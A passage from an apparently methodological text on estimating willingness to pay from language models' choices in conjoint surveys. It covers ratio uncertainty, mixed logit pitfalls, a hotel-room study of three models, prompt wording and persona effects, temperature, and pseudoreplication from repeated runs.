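Willingness to pay is an attribute's coefficient divided by the size of the price coefficient, so scale cancels, as it does in importance shares. If these coefficients are 2.0 and 0.02 for language model X, and 1.0 and 0.01 for language model Y, willingness to pay is $100 for both. Willingness to pay is therefore better than raw coefficients for comparing language models.

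However, the $100 figure is an extrapolation. Prices in the survey ran from $0 to $50, so no two services could differ by more than $50. Even when an accurate service is $50 more expensive than an otherwise identical inaccurate one, its utility is still 1.0 higher and it is chosen 73% of the time. The researcher never observes a price gap large enough to offset accuracy on its own, and has to assume that the second $50 matters exactly as much as the first. If every dollar above $50 counted double, accuracy would be worth $75. The $25 figure for speed is safer because it is well inside the surveyed range.

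Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, defines willingness to pay more generally as the ratio of how fast utility changes with the attribute to how fast it changes with the price. The simple formula applies when both effects are linear. If utility depends on the logarithm of the price, the ratio changes with the price, and the researcher can't just multiply it by the size of the improvement. In one of Hess's examples, a trip costs 10 and each minute saved is worth 0.2 at that price. Saving thirty minutes is then worth about 8.2, not the 6 that multiplying would give, because each further unit of cost lowers utility a little less than the one before.

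### How precise the ratio is

Both coefficients are estimates, so their ratio is uncertain too. The *delta method* combines their standard errors:

$$SE(w)=|w|\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\beta_k^2}+\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\beta_p^2}-\frac{2\sigma_{kp}}{\beta_k\beta_p}}$$

Here *σ*<sub>k</sub> and *σ*<sub>p</sub> are the standard errors of the attribute and price coefficients, and *σ*<sub>kp</sub> is their covariance. Suppose the standard errors are 0.25 for accuracy and 0.005 for price, and the covariance is zero. The $100 estimate then has a standard error of $28, and 80% of its variance comes from the price coefficient.

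The *Krinsky-Robb* method uses the same kind of simulation as the intervals for importance shares, but calculates the ratio in each draw. The two methods give quite different intervals in the example:

| Standard error of the price coefficient | Delta method | Krinsky-Robb |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | $45 to $155 | $61 to $202 |
| 0.010 | −$1 to $201 | $37 to about $600 |

The simulated intervals extend upwards because a price coefficient near zero makes the ratio very large. In the second row, about 2% of the draws have a positive price coefficient, which makes willingness to pay negative.

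Economists disagree about what to do when the price coefficient could be close to zero. Carson and Czajkowski (2019) argued that the willingness-to-pay ratio then has no defined standard error, and proposed an exponential formula that forces the price coefficient to be negative. Daly, Hess and Ortúzar (2023), in *Estimating willingness-to-pay from discrete choice models*, reply that Carson and Czajkowski confuse uncertainty about one fixed number with variation across a population. With fixed coefficients, the ratio is a maximum likelihood estimate, and the delta method gives its correct large-sample standard error. They also oppose forcing the sign, because a positive price coefficient can be a sign of a problem in the data.

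Their reply is convincing on the standard error. But they also point out that the theory doesn't determine the shape of the estimate's distribution far from its peak, where the ends of a 95% interval lie. Hess advises against simulating the standard errors of ratios, since the result depends on how the researcher writes the utility function. Intervals based on the likelihood don't depend on this choice. They include every value of *w* that fits the answers nearly as well as the best one. If the price coefficient is only two standard errors from zero, as in the second row, such an interval would be more informative than either of those in the table.

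### When the price coefficient varies

A mixed logit can imply an infinite average willingness to pay even when the median is sensible. Suppose every respondent values accuracy at 2.0, but the size of the price coefficient is spread evenly between 0 and 0.04. The median willingness to pay is then $100. The half of respondents with coefficients between 0.02 and 0.04 contribute about $35 to the average. The quarter between 0.01 and 0.02 are half as numerous but would pay twice as much, so they also contribute about $35. Each further halving of the range adds the same amount, so the average is infinite.

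Daly, Hess and Train (2012) prove in *Assuring finite moments for willingness to pay in random coefficients models* that willingness to pay has no finite mean if the density of the price coefficient is above zero at zero, as with any normal distribution. A lognormal distribution avoids the problem because its density falls fast enough as the coefficient approaches zero.

Simulation can hide an infinite mean, because the average of a finite number of draws is always finite. The same paper simulated the value of travel time ten times, each time with ten million draws of the cost coefficient. With a uniform distribution starting at zero, the ten simulated means averaged 60.2, with a standard deviation of 13.9. With a normal distribution, they averaged 1.9, with a standard deviation of 6.6. An analyst who ran the simulation only once could easily have published a plausible mean when no finite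 mean exists.

Some researchers keep the price coefficient fixed, as Jin and colleagues did in their travel study, but this assumes that all respondents are equally sensitive to price. Another option is to estimate the logit in *willingness-to-pay space*. The researcher rewrites utility as

$$V=-\lambda\,(p-w_1x_1-w_2x_2-\dots)$$

where *p* is the price, *λ* is the size of the price coefficient, and each *w* is a willingness to pay. In the example, *λ* is 0.02 and the *w*'s are 100, 50 and 25. The program estimates them directly, with their standard errors. If the coefficients are fixed, this is the same logit in a different notation, and it gives the same estimates and the same fit. If they vary, the researcher can choose a distribution for each *w* that has a finite mean.

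That finite mean comes from the researcher's assumption, and Hess shows that different assumptions can lead to very different averages. If *λ* and the *w*'s vary independently, respondents who are more sensitive to price are also more sensitive to accuracy. If the original coefficients vary independently, respondents who are more sensitive to price have a lower willingness to pay. The two versions are equivalent when all coefficients are lognormal and the researcher estimates every correlation between them.

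### The hotel-room study

Reusens and colleagues avoid random coefficients by fitting a separate multinomial logit to each language model. Their study applies willingness to pay to a language model's choices more fully than any other so far. The room attributes come from a survey of Hong Kong hotel guests that Masiero, Heo and Pan published in 2015. Rooms differ in view (city or harbour), floor (10th, 18th or 26th), access to the hotel club, wine and beer in the free minibar, a guest smartphone, whether the guest can cancel, and price (HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night in steps of HK$400). Each of the 480 possible rooms appears once in the 240 tasks.

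The language models, which chose for a user at temperature zero, were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first two were already fairly old by the time of the study. This table gives each coefficient and the willingness to pay in Hong Kong dollars, next to the 2015 estimates for hotel guests:

| Attribute | Llama: coefficient | Llama: HK$ | GPT-4o: coefficient | GPT-4o: HK$ | Gemini: coefficient | Gemini: HK$ | Guests: HK$ |
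|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 0.53 | 511 | 0.32 | 116 | 3.09 | 264 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 0.11 | 8 | 0.38 | 11 | 1.63 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1.94 | 1,874 | 3.72 | 1,349 | 9.94 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer | 0.34 | 325 | 0.84 | 304 | 1.94 | 165 | 226 |
| Smartphone | 1.33 | 1,287 | 1.04 | 377 | 1.50 | 128 | 164 |
| Cancellation | 1.68 | 1,616 | 1.96 | 712 | 5.14 | 439 | 122 |
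| Price | −1.17 | | −3.12 | | −13.25 | | |

The coefficients look odd at first because Reusens and colleagues divided every attribute by its standard deviation before fitting the logit. To get back to money, we have to undo that step. The five prices appear equally often, so their standard deviation is HK$566. Half the rooms have a harbour view, so the standard deviation of that attribute, coded 0 or 1, is 0.5. For Llama's harbour view,

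$$w=\frac{0.53/0.5}{1.17/566}\approx 513$$

The published figure is HK$511, and the small gap comes from rounding in the coefficients.

Gemini's coefficient for club access is five times Llama's (9.94 against 1.94), but its willingness to pay is less than half as large (HK$849 against HK$1,874) because its price coefficient is eleven times Llama's. Gemini's choices followed all the attributes much more consistently, which also shows in its pseudo-R² of 0.92, compared with 0.63 for Llama. Comparing the club coefficients alone would therefore give the wrong answer about which model valued access more in money.

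Estimated willingness to pay for the view and the floor was lower for all three language models than for the guests, and for the club and free cancellation it was higher. Reusens and colleagues treat the human figures as a reference, not the correct answer, which is sensible because they come from one hotel more than a decade ago. Adjusting the human figures for inflation to 2025 raises them by about 18% and doesn't change the pattern.

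The study reports no standard errors or intervals for willingness to pay. The significance tests on the coefficients give some idea of the uncertainty. GPT-4o's coefficient for the view was not significantly different from zero, so neither is its HK$116. Repeating the survey with the two rooms in each task swapped gives another indication:

| Attribute | Llama: original, swapped | GPT-4o: original, swapped | Gemini: original, swapped |
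|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511, 193 | 116, 365 | 264, 241 |
| Club access | 1,874, 1,529 | 1,349, 1,473 | 849, 725 |

Llama's published results for the swapped survey are inconsistent. Its coefficients imply a willingness to pay of HK$363 for the view and HK$15 per floor, but the published values are HK$193 and HK$28. Exchanging the coefficients for view and floor removes both discrepancies, so one of the two tables probably has them the wrong way round.

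The logit also included a constant for option B, which can be converted into money in the same way. In the original survey, Llama's preference for the first option was worth about HK$957 a night, almost twice as much as the harbour view. Gemini's was worth about HK$103. A uniform preference for one position doesn't necessarily distort the values of the other attributes, because the constant absorbs it. But a hotel could gain more from being first in Llama's prompt than from having a better view.

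### Wording, currency and temperature

Club access had the longest description in the prompt. Every room's text mentioned the club's breakfast and its evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, even when the room did not include access. When Reusens and colleagues deleted those details, Llama's willingness to pay for the club fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Averaged over both orders, the figure fell by roughly half for all three language models.

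Reusens and colleagues also tried the reverse with the view, mentioning famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets over the water in its description. Gemini's willingness to pay for the view almost doubled, and GPT-4o's and Llama's more than quadrupled. They warn that hotels could use such descriptions to manipulate travel assistants.

That warning is reasonable, but the results don't prove that the language models were irrational. Breakfast and cocktails are worth money, and a traveller who knows only that a hotel has a "club" might well pay less for it. A test of length alone would need to add words that give no new information about the room.

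The three paraphrases come closer to this, since they change the style of the description but keep most of the content. Gemini's estimates stayed within a narrow range. GPT-4o's varied more, and Llama's varied so much that the ranges for the view, the club and the smartphone included negative values. A new random set of 240 pairs gave similar results for Gemini, except for the floor. The estimates for Llama and GPT-4o were less stable, and in one run GPT-4o's value for a higher floor was close to zero. Comparing results across sets of pairs is the closest the study gets to a confidence interval, because a standard error is meant to account for differences between samples of tasks.

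Changing the currency mattered less. The researchers converted prices to US dollars in the prompt and back to Hong Kong dollars for the analysis. Most estimates were similar, although GPT-4o's estimated willingness to pay for the club rose above Llama's. In one run, Llama preferred lower floors.

To test temperature, they ran the survey ten times in each order at a temperature of 0.7. The estimates from the pooled answers were close to those at temperature zero, as we would expect if temperature mainly affects scale. Single runs varied most for Llama and least for Gemini.

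### What the model learns about the user

A travel assistant usually knows something about its user, so Reusens and colleagues first added the user's past choices to the prompt. Three examples in which the user had picked the more expensive room multiplied the value of club access by 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini. The resulting values were roughly HK$8,500 to HK$12,000 a night, several times the price of the most expensive room.

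Three examples of a user choosing cheap rooms lowered the value of the club for all three language models but raised the value of the view. A single example had mixed effects. When the researchers wrote one in which the rooms differed sharply and the user picked the cheaper room, values fell for Llama and Gemini, but most rose for GPT-4o.

Descriptions of the user had even larger effects. In the business version, a company pays for everything and wants the stay to be as comfortable as possible. The value of club access rose to HK$9,746 for Llama, HK$12,730 for GPT-4o and HK$92,562 for Gemini, compared with HK$513 for business travellers in the human survey.

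The estimate that Gemini would pay HK$92,562 a night for breakfast and cocktails is 58 times the largest price difference that any task could contain, so its choices don't show that it would pay that much. All of Gemini's other values rose too, by factors of 26 to 131, which suggests that the price coefficient had shrunk almost to zero. That is a reasonable response to the prompt, because price should hardly matter if the company pays, but dividing by a number close to zero produces an absurd sum. It would be better to report that Gemini almost ignored the price than to give an amount in dollars.

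The student version describes someone who wants to travel the world as cheaply as possible. Gemini then always picked the cheaper room, which is perfect separation, so the researchers could not fit the logit. About a fifth of random pairs have equal prices, so something else must have decided those choices. The answers still contain information about willingness to pay. When prices differed, they differed by at least HK$400, so no combination of advantages in those tasks was worth HK$400 to Gemini.

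Llama and GPT-4o also picked the cheaper room in more than 95% of tasks, but with enough exceptions to estimate willingness to pay. Some results were strange, such as Llama's value of −HK$190 for club access, which had a statistically significant coefficient. With so few exceptions, a handful of unusual tasks can determine the sign. When the researchers combined the student with three cheap examples, Llama's values all became positive, while GPT-4o's became negative for the floor and the minibar.

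For Gemini, combining the business traveller with three expensive examples made the price coefficient positive. The formula would then give a negative willingness to pay for every amenity with a positive coefficient, and Reusens and colleagues rightly don't report these figures. They suggest that Gemini equated a higher price with greater comfort. A simpler possibility is that Gemini just continued the only consistent pattern in the three examples, which was that the user chose the more expensive room. Either way, price no longer worked as a cost, and a formula that forced the coefficient to be negative would have hidden this problem.

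### The smaller models that dropped out

The researchers dropped four smaller models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's Claude models. These models showed position bias and had positive price coefficients, and the logit regressions explained little of their choices.

The selection matters for the study's first hypothesis, that state-of-the-art language models have interpretable values. The rule was also less strict for the larger models, since Gemini stayed in despite a positive coefficient in one condition and perfect separation in another. Readers could have judged how common the failures are if the paper had reported the coefficients of all seven models and left the dollar column blank where the ratio made no sense.

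In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six language models a survey on water quality in which a household votes on a cleaner river basin at a stated yearly tax. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 answers of the first round, even at $3,000 a year for a household with an income of $75,000. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at that tax. The results table includes both models, with a dash instead of a willingness-to-pay estimate wherever yes votes did not fall significantly as the tax rose. Haiku has a dash in all nine scenarios and GPT-4o mini in seven. GPT-4o mini's two remaining estimates are both above the highest tax in the survey, and the table marks them as such.

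### What the number means without a budget

When the respondent is a person, the price coefficient measures what a dollar is worth to them, because money spent on a hotel room can't be spent on anything else. Economists call this value the *marginal utility of income*. A richer person usually has a smaller price coefficient and a higher willingness to pay.

A language model has no income, so picking the expensive room doesn't leave it with less to spend on other things. In Alexander and Kling's words, "a model never pays". The problem is milder in surveys of people. They don't pay for hypothetical rooms either, but researchers can sometimes compare their answers with what they later spend. Researchers can't do this for a model because it has no spending of its own.

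When a prompt doesn't mention a budget, the model's answers may still depend on an assumed one. Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025), in *Using LLMs for Market Research*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, play a customer choosing toothpaste. Its willingness to pay for fluoride was $4.42 when the prompt stated the customer's income and $4.95 when it didn't, so they suggest that GPT's generic customer is wealthier than the one described. The baseline hotel prompt doesn't mention the traveller's means, so Llama's HK$1,874 and Gemini's HK$849 could come from different assumptions about the traveller rather than different views of the club.

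Stating a budget has a large effect on willingness to pay. Alexander and Kling told the models they were advising a household with an income of $35,000, $75,000 or $200,000. In the 69 comparisons they could score, willingness to pay never fell as income rose. For the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, a 10% higher income raised willingness to pay by roughly 10% to 22%, whereas studies of people usually find much less than 10%. At $75,000, Claude's estimates averaged about four times the human ones, and GPT's about six times. These models clearly use the stated budget, but Alexander and Kling caution that the models could be applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income.

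Even with a stated budget, the amount depends on how the researcher asks. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling asked the older models to name the highest tax the household should accept. Haiku's typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, but it later voted yes to $3,000 every time for a household with a lower income. If either answer reflected what the model was willing to have the household pay, the two should have been much closer.

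Willingness to pay is better read as an *exchange rate* that the choices imply. Gemini's HK$849 then means that adding club access to a room has the same effect on its answer as lowering the price by HK$849, which doesn't require Gemini to own or want money. Researchers can test this reading with two rooms that differ only in price and club access. The fitted logit predicts that Gemini will pick the room with access when it costs HK$400 more and the other room when the difference is HK$1,200. At HK$800 the two are nearly tied, and the rooms' positions in the prompt should decide. Reusens and colleagues fitted the logit to all their tasks, so their study doesn't test such predictions, but a test would take only a few dozen prompts.

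The exchange rate matters when a model spends someone else's money. A user who would pay HK$437 for the club loses out if the assistant books it for HK$1,200 more. Alexander and Kling argue that a model acting as an adviser should meet a higher standard than a survey respondent. If a person would pay less for a policy that delivers strictly more, we may attribute this to limited attention, but an adviser who recommends it has made a mistake.

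A dollar amount is harder to interpret when the model chooses for itself, as in the chatbot example. Nobody pays the monthly fee, so "$100 for accuracy" means only that the text about accuracy and the text about price have offsetting effects on the answer. The amount may also depend on what else is in the survey. After Brand and colleagues added brands and flavours to the toothpaste survey, GPT-3.5 Turbo's value for fluoride rose to $8.20, while people's values in their two surveys were $2.60 and $2.90.

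Hess points out that any attribute can replace price in the denominator. If "slow" in the chatbot example means a wait 20 seconds longer than "fast", each second has a coefficient of −0.025, and accuracy is worth 80 seconds of waiting. The model doesn't experience the wait or pay the fee, and 80 seconds is again well outside the range of the survey. But a figure in seconds is less likely to make readers imagine that the model is spending money.

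## Whether repeated runs count as respondents

The standard errors of coefficients, importance shares and willingness to pay depend on how many independent answers the researcher has. Surveying more people adds independent answers, but the easiest way to get more data from a language model is to run the same survey again. Yi and colleagues did this 150 times per chatbot "to ensure statistical robustness".

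If the prompt, the model and the settings stay the same, so does the probability of each answer. As Mohammadi points out, repeating a prompt only draws more answers from the same distribution, so it can't show whether the wording affects the answer. After 150 runs, a researcher knows quite precisely how often the model gives each answer to that exact prompt, but has learned nothing about other prompts or models.

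*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) gives the example of a study that analyses 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 participants. Ecologists call this mistake *pseudoreplication*, and it will make the study's confidence intervals much too narrow.

### How 1,800 rows can hold 12 answers

Suppose a survey has 12 tasks, each about a different medical question, and the two chatbot services in each task differ only in empathy. At temperature zero, the chatbot under study picks the more empathetic service for 9 of the 12 questions. The researcher repeats the survey 150 times and gets the same 12 answers each time.

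The empathy coefficient is ln(9/3), or 1.10, with or without the repetitions. With 12 answers, its standard error is 0.67 and its 95% interval is −0.21 to 2.41. If the researcher enters all 1,800 rows as independent answers, the standard error falls by a factor of √150, or about 12, to 0.054, and the interval narrows to 0.99 to 1.21, even though runs 2 to 150 added no information.

If the researcher cares only about these 12 prompts, there is hardly any uncertainty, because the chatbot's answers to them are known. But a claim that the chatbot values empathy in medical conversations also covers questions the survey didn't include, so the sample size for that claim is 12.

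Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*:

$$\text{DEFF}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}$$

Here *n* is the number of rows, *m* is the number of runs per task, and *ρ* is the correlation between two answers to the same task, after subtracting the logit's predicted probability from each. The correct standard error is the naive one multiplied by the square root of the design effect, √DEFF. When all runs agree, *ρ* is 1, the design effect is 150, and the effective sample size is 1,800/150 = 12.

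At temperature 1 the runs will differ, and *ρ* will usually be smaller. Suppose the chatbot picks empathy 90% of the time for half the questions and 50% of the time for the other half. A logit with only an empathy coefficient predicts 70% for every question. The true probabilities have a variance of 0.04 around 0.7, and dividing that by 0.7 × 0.3 gives a *ρ* of 0.19.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Prompts | Design effect | Effective answers |
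|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 1.0 | 12 |
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 2.7 | 44 |
| 12 | 150 | 1,800 | 29.4 | 61 |
| 180 | 10 | 1,800 | 2.7 | 663 |
| 1,800 | 1 | 1,800 | 1.0 | 1,800 |

With 12 tasks, the effective sample size cannot exceed 12/0.19, or about 63, however many runs the researcher adds. Spreading the same 1,800 prompts over 180 tasks instead of 12 gives about eleven times as much information.

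If the logit included whatever makes the chatbot favour empathy more for some questions, *ρ* would be zero and all 1,800 rows would count as independent observations. Sampled answers to one prompt are independent draws, so they are correlated only to the extent that the utility function is wrong for that task. Buchanan and Foster estimate the risk preferences of closed models from repeated answers to 400 pairs of portfolios, each shown in both orders. They argue that the ordinary likelihood gives the right standard errors because the repeated answers are random draws. This holds only if return and risk fully explain each model's choices, which they did not quite do for the open-weight models. If the closed models are similar, the published standard errors are somewhat too small.

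### Clustering by task, not by run

*Cluster-robust* standard errors allow any correlation within groups of rows and assume independence only between groups. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* gives the formula for a linear regression. For a logit, the information matrix *I* takes the place of the regression's matrix:

$$\hat V=\frac{G}{G-1}\,I^{-1}\left(\sum_{g=1}^{G}s_g s_g^{\top}\right)I^{-1},\qquad s_g=\sum_{\text{rows in }g}(y-p)\,d$$

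*G* is the number of groups, *y* is 1 if the respondent picked option A, and *p* and *d* are defined as in the D-error calculation. In human surveys each group is one respondent, because a person's answers to different tasks tend to be correlated.

Copying this practice with runs as the groups can give an absurd standard error of exactly zero. This happens in the example where all runs agree. Every run has the same *s*<sub>g</sub>, and the logit makes these terms sum to zero, so each of them is zero. Grouping by task instead gives a standard error of 0.70, which is the earlier 0.67 corrected for the small number of groups. With so few groups, a *t*-distribution with 11 degrees of freedom is safer than a normal distribution, and it gives an interval of −0.43 to 2.63. Both orders of a pair belong in the same group. If all the tasks in a run share a conversation, the researcher should also allow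 for correlation within runs.

### What temperature does to the coefficients

Since the software divides the logits by the temperature *τ*, it divides the log-odds of a one-token answer too. A model that picks A 70% of the time at temperature 1 has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. At temperature 0.5 the log-odds double, so the odds are squared to 5.44, and the model picks A 84.5% of the time. If the logit gap is a sum of attribute effects, every coefficient doubles too. Here are the results for the respondent in the running example:

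| Temperature | A choice that is 70% at temperature 1 | Accuracy coefficient | Price coefficient | Importance of accuracy | Willingness to pay for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.4% | 1.0 | −0.01 | 44% | $100 |
| 1 | 70.0% | 2.0 | −0.02 | 44% | $100 |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 4.0 | −0.04 | 44% | $100 |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 20.0 | −0.20 | 44% | $100 |

The last two columns don't change because importance shares and willingness to pay are ratios of coefficients. But those ratios are much harder to estimate from sampled answers at a temperature of 0.1, because the less likely option almost never appears.

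The result holds only if the software samples from all the tokens. Many services also offer *top-p* sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability. Suppose that total is 0.9, the software applies the temperature first, and the model chooses A over B with probability 0.8 at temperature 1. A alone doesn't reach 0.9, so the software keeps both options and the probability stays at 0.8. At temperature 0.5, A's probability would be 0.94, which passes the limit, so the software discards B and the model answers A every time. Some tasks then look certain while others are unaffected, which can distort the ratios too. Buchanan and Foster set top-p to 1 for this reason.

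The model must also answer without reasoning first. Suppose it does reason first, and its reasoning can open in eight ways. Seven of them, with probability 0.1 each, always lead to A, and the eighth, with probability 0.3, always leads to B. At temperature 1, the model answers A 70% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the software squares the probabilities of the openings and rescales them. Before rescaling, the seven openings together get 0.07 and the eighth gets 0.09, so the share of A drops to 44% and the apparent preference reverses.

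High temperatures can also damage a model's reasoning. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* tested GPT-4o at a temperature of 1.5 but dropped that setting after some outputs ran to hundreds of lines and the explanations were occasionally incoherent.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, usually ten times per prompt. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities estimated at different temperatures correlated above 0.99. That fits the simple rule, since correlation does not depend on scale. The number of answers per prompt mattered more than temperature, at least for GPT-4o.

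Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, estimated the scale directly by having two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write assessments of several gambles and then choose one. GPT-4o's scale fell by about half, from 107 to 52, between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.5. It would have fallen to a fifth if scale were inversely proportional to temperature. The drop may have been smaller because the temperature also affected the written assessments. The results for Claude were inconclusive, and Helzner calculates that a second task, on insurance claims, would probably have missed even an effect as large as GPT-4o's.

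### What is left at temperature zero

In Helzner's study, GPT-4o's scale was still finite at temperature zero (about 110), where the rule would make it infinite. Some of this may come from the statistical assumptions, but a finite scale is what we would expect if the fitted utility misses part of what drives the answers. Let the logit gap in task *t* be the sum of the attribute effects plus a deviation *η*<sub>t</sub> that the attributes don't explain. If *η* follows a logistic distribution with scale *s*, independent of the attributes, the estimated coefficients are roughly

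$$\hat\beta\approx\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}$$

With *s* at 0.5, an accuracy effect of 2.0 gives a coefficient of about 1.8 at temperature 1, 2.8 at temperature 0.5 and 4.0 at temperature zero. So the coefficient less than doubles when the temperature halves, and it levels off as the temperature approaches zero.

At temperature zero, the random term consists entirely of *η*, much as Reusens and colleagues argued. A large coefficient therefore shows that the attributes predict the answers well, not that the model's preference is strong. Adding a missing interaction to the utility function would make all the coefficients larger. Since *η*<sub>t</sub> is the same every time the model is given task *t*, only new tasks can average it out.

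Repeating a survey at temperature zero can still reveal technical problems. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends doing so because numerical rounding and unannounced model updates can change the answers. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), a test of how well models judge their own answers, got identical outputs from some models in 40 repetitions, while others had a test-retest correlation of 0.929. It calls this consistency across repetitions "code-stability", to distinguish it from agreement between different versions of the test.

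Single answers can be unstable even when averages are stable. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 50 models. When a question appeared twice with an identical prompt, the two answers matched in only 70.5% of cases. But 35 questions each appeared in two questionnaires, and the models' averages over the two sets of answers correlated at 0.915. The coefficients in a choice experiment also combine many answers, so they may be fairly stable too.

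### The dispute over mixed logit

Yi and colleagues fitted mixed logit models to their replications, whereas Reusens and colleagues reject mixed logit for a single language model in a single setting. They argue that the language model's answers are independent draws from one distribution, so differences between runs are sampling noise rather than stable differences in taste.

If every task has its own conversation and nothing else changes, the mathematics supports Reusens and colleagues. The probability of a run's whole sequence of answers is then the product of the probabilities of the individual answers:

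$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T)=P(y_1)\times P(y_2)\times\dots\times P(y_T)$$

In a mixed logit, a run that picks empathy in one task is more likely to pick it in the next, because its coefficients stay the same across tasks. Here, the joint probability of a run's choices is the product of the individual choice probabilities, so the choices are independent and the true standard deviation of the coefficients across runs is zero. A study could still report a non-zero estimate.

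**Earlier answers in the conversation.** Suppose a chatbot is indifferent to empathy and chooses at random in the first task, but repeats that choice 80% of the time in the second task because it can see its first answer. It would pick the more empathetic response both times in 40% of runs and neither time in another 40%. A mixed logit fitted to these choices would estimate a mean preference for empathy of zero and a standard deviation of about 3.6, as if half the runs liked empathy and half disliked it, many of them strongly.

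If the company updates the chatbot halfway through the study and its empathy coefficient rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the standard deviation across runs will be about 0.5. The runs do differ, but recording the version and estimating separate coefficients for each version would describe the change better than a bell curve. Lin warns that evidence of a model's reliability stops applying with each new version.

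If the prompts give the chatbot a nurse persona in some runs and a patient persona in others, its answers may vary systematically between runs because the prompts differ.

A wrong utility function can make a mixed logit estimate a standard deviation above zero even if all runs have the same coefficients. Suppose each extra dollar matters less than the one before, but the plain logit assumes a constant effect. It will then predict near-certain choices at large price gaps, where the chatbot's real choices are more evenly split. A mixed logit predicts more even splits there, so it can fit better. The false standard deviation should be small when each run has many tasks, because a mixed logit implies that choices within a run are correlated, and the data will lack that correlation.

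A researcher can check whether the answers within a run are linked by counting the empathetic picks in each run. If each of 12 tasks has a 70% chance of an empathetic pick and the answers are independent, the count should have a standard deviation of √(12 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 1.6. If the observed figure is 3, something connects the answers. The researcher can also shuffle the answers to each task among the runs and fit the mixed logit again. Shuffling removes the effects of shared conversations and updates but does not correct a wrong utility function. If the mixed logit's estimated standard deviation persists after shuffling, that suggests the utility function is wrong.

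The six-chatbot abstract doesn't specify whether the tasks in a replication shared a conversation. Using a mixed logit may not have distorted the coefficients much, because with identical runs the standard deviations should be near zero and the means close to those of a multinomial logit. The claim that the chatbots differ significantly is less well supported. If all 150 replications used the same dozen or so tasks, each chatbot supplied far fewer independent answers than rows of data, and the study had to estimate the effects of seven attributes from those answers. The evidence would be much better if each replication drew new tasks at random.

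### Choosing the unit that fits the claim

What counts as a respondent depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to:

| Claim | What the researcher needs to sample |
|---|---|
| How often the chatbot gives each answer to these exact prompts | Runs |
| How it weighs the attributes in other tasks of the same kind | Tasks |
| How it weighs them when someone words the question differently | Wordings |
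| How its answers vary with the person it plays or advises | Personas |
| How chatbots in general weigh them | Chatbots |

By this standard, a study of six chatbots has a sample of six for any claim about chatbots in general, no matter how many times it repeats the survey.

A mixed logit makes sense when the units are sampled wordings, scenarios or personas. Suppose the empathy coefficient varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.6, and a single run of 12 tasks estimates it with a sampling variance of 0.4. With *W* wordings and *R* runs of each, the standard error of the average coefficient is

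$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.6^2}{W}+\frac{0.4}{WR}}$$

With 150 prompts, one wording run 150 times gives 0.60, while 50 wordings run three times each give 0.10. The estimated standard deviation is also useful in itself, because it shows how much the result depends on the wording. But nobody has a list of all reasonable wordings to draw from, and 50 paraphrases by one researcher or one model may be more alike than the questions users would write.

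*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) treats simulated people as the units and measures reliability as the correlation between two independent answers from the same simulated person. A high correlation means the simulated people differ from each other by more than the model's random variation. Because both answers come from the same prompt, the study also retests with reworded questions.

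*Beyond Averages* (2026) nests runs within personas. It simulated 52 shoppers under 12 promotions, with five runs of each combination, for 3,120 responses per model and prompt type. In some versions, the model wrote out its reasoning once per shopper and run, and the researchers pasted that text into all 12 prompts. The shared text is a common cause of those 12 answers, so an analysis of the data should include variation between runs as well as between shoppers.

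Variation between personas still reflects how the model reacts to descriptions of people, which can differ from how people vary. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed single details of simulated respondents and compared the effects with human data, which supported an effect of the respondent's role but not of gender. A mixed logit fitted across such personas could estimate a spread of tastes that partly reflects the language model's assumptions about women and men.

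### Getting more from each prompt

It takes 2,100 runs to estimate a 70% choice probability with a standard error of one percentage point, but a single pass through an open-weight model gives the exact probability. Buchanan and Foster estimated each open-weight model's preferences from 680 pairs of portfolios and their mirror images, with one pass per prompt. Google's service returned the first token's probabilities for one of its models, so some of their tests on that model also needed only one query per prompt. Exact probabilities have no sampling noise, so everything the regression fails to explain is a deviation *η*<sub>t</sub>.

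If the probabilities are hidden, a *hierarchical model* can estimate both kinds of variation. It adds a random term for each task to the logit and, where the design includes them, random coefficients for wordings or personas. A few repeated runs help because, from one answer per task, the researcher can't tell whether the language model strongly prefers A or is nearly indifferent and happened to answer A. With five or ten answers, the researcher can begin to distinguish the two, and beyond that the money is usually better spent on new tasks.

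Because prompts cost little, researchers may be tempted to keep sampling until a coefficient becomes significant. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* simulated this with human-style data in which no attribute had an effect. It tested one attribute level after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests at the 5% level produced a false positive at some point in about 35% of the simulations.

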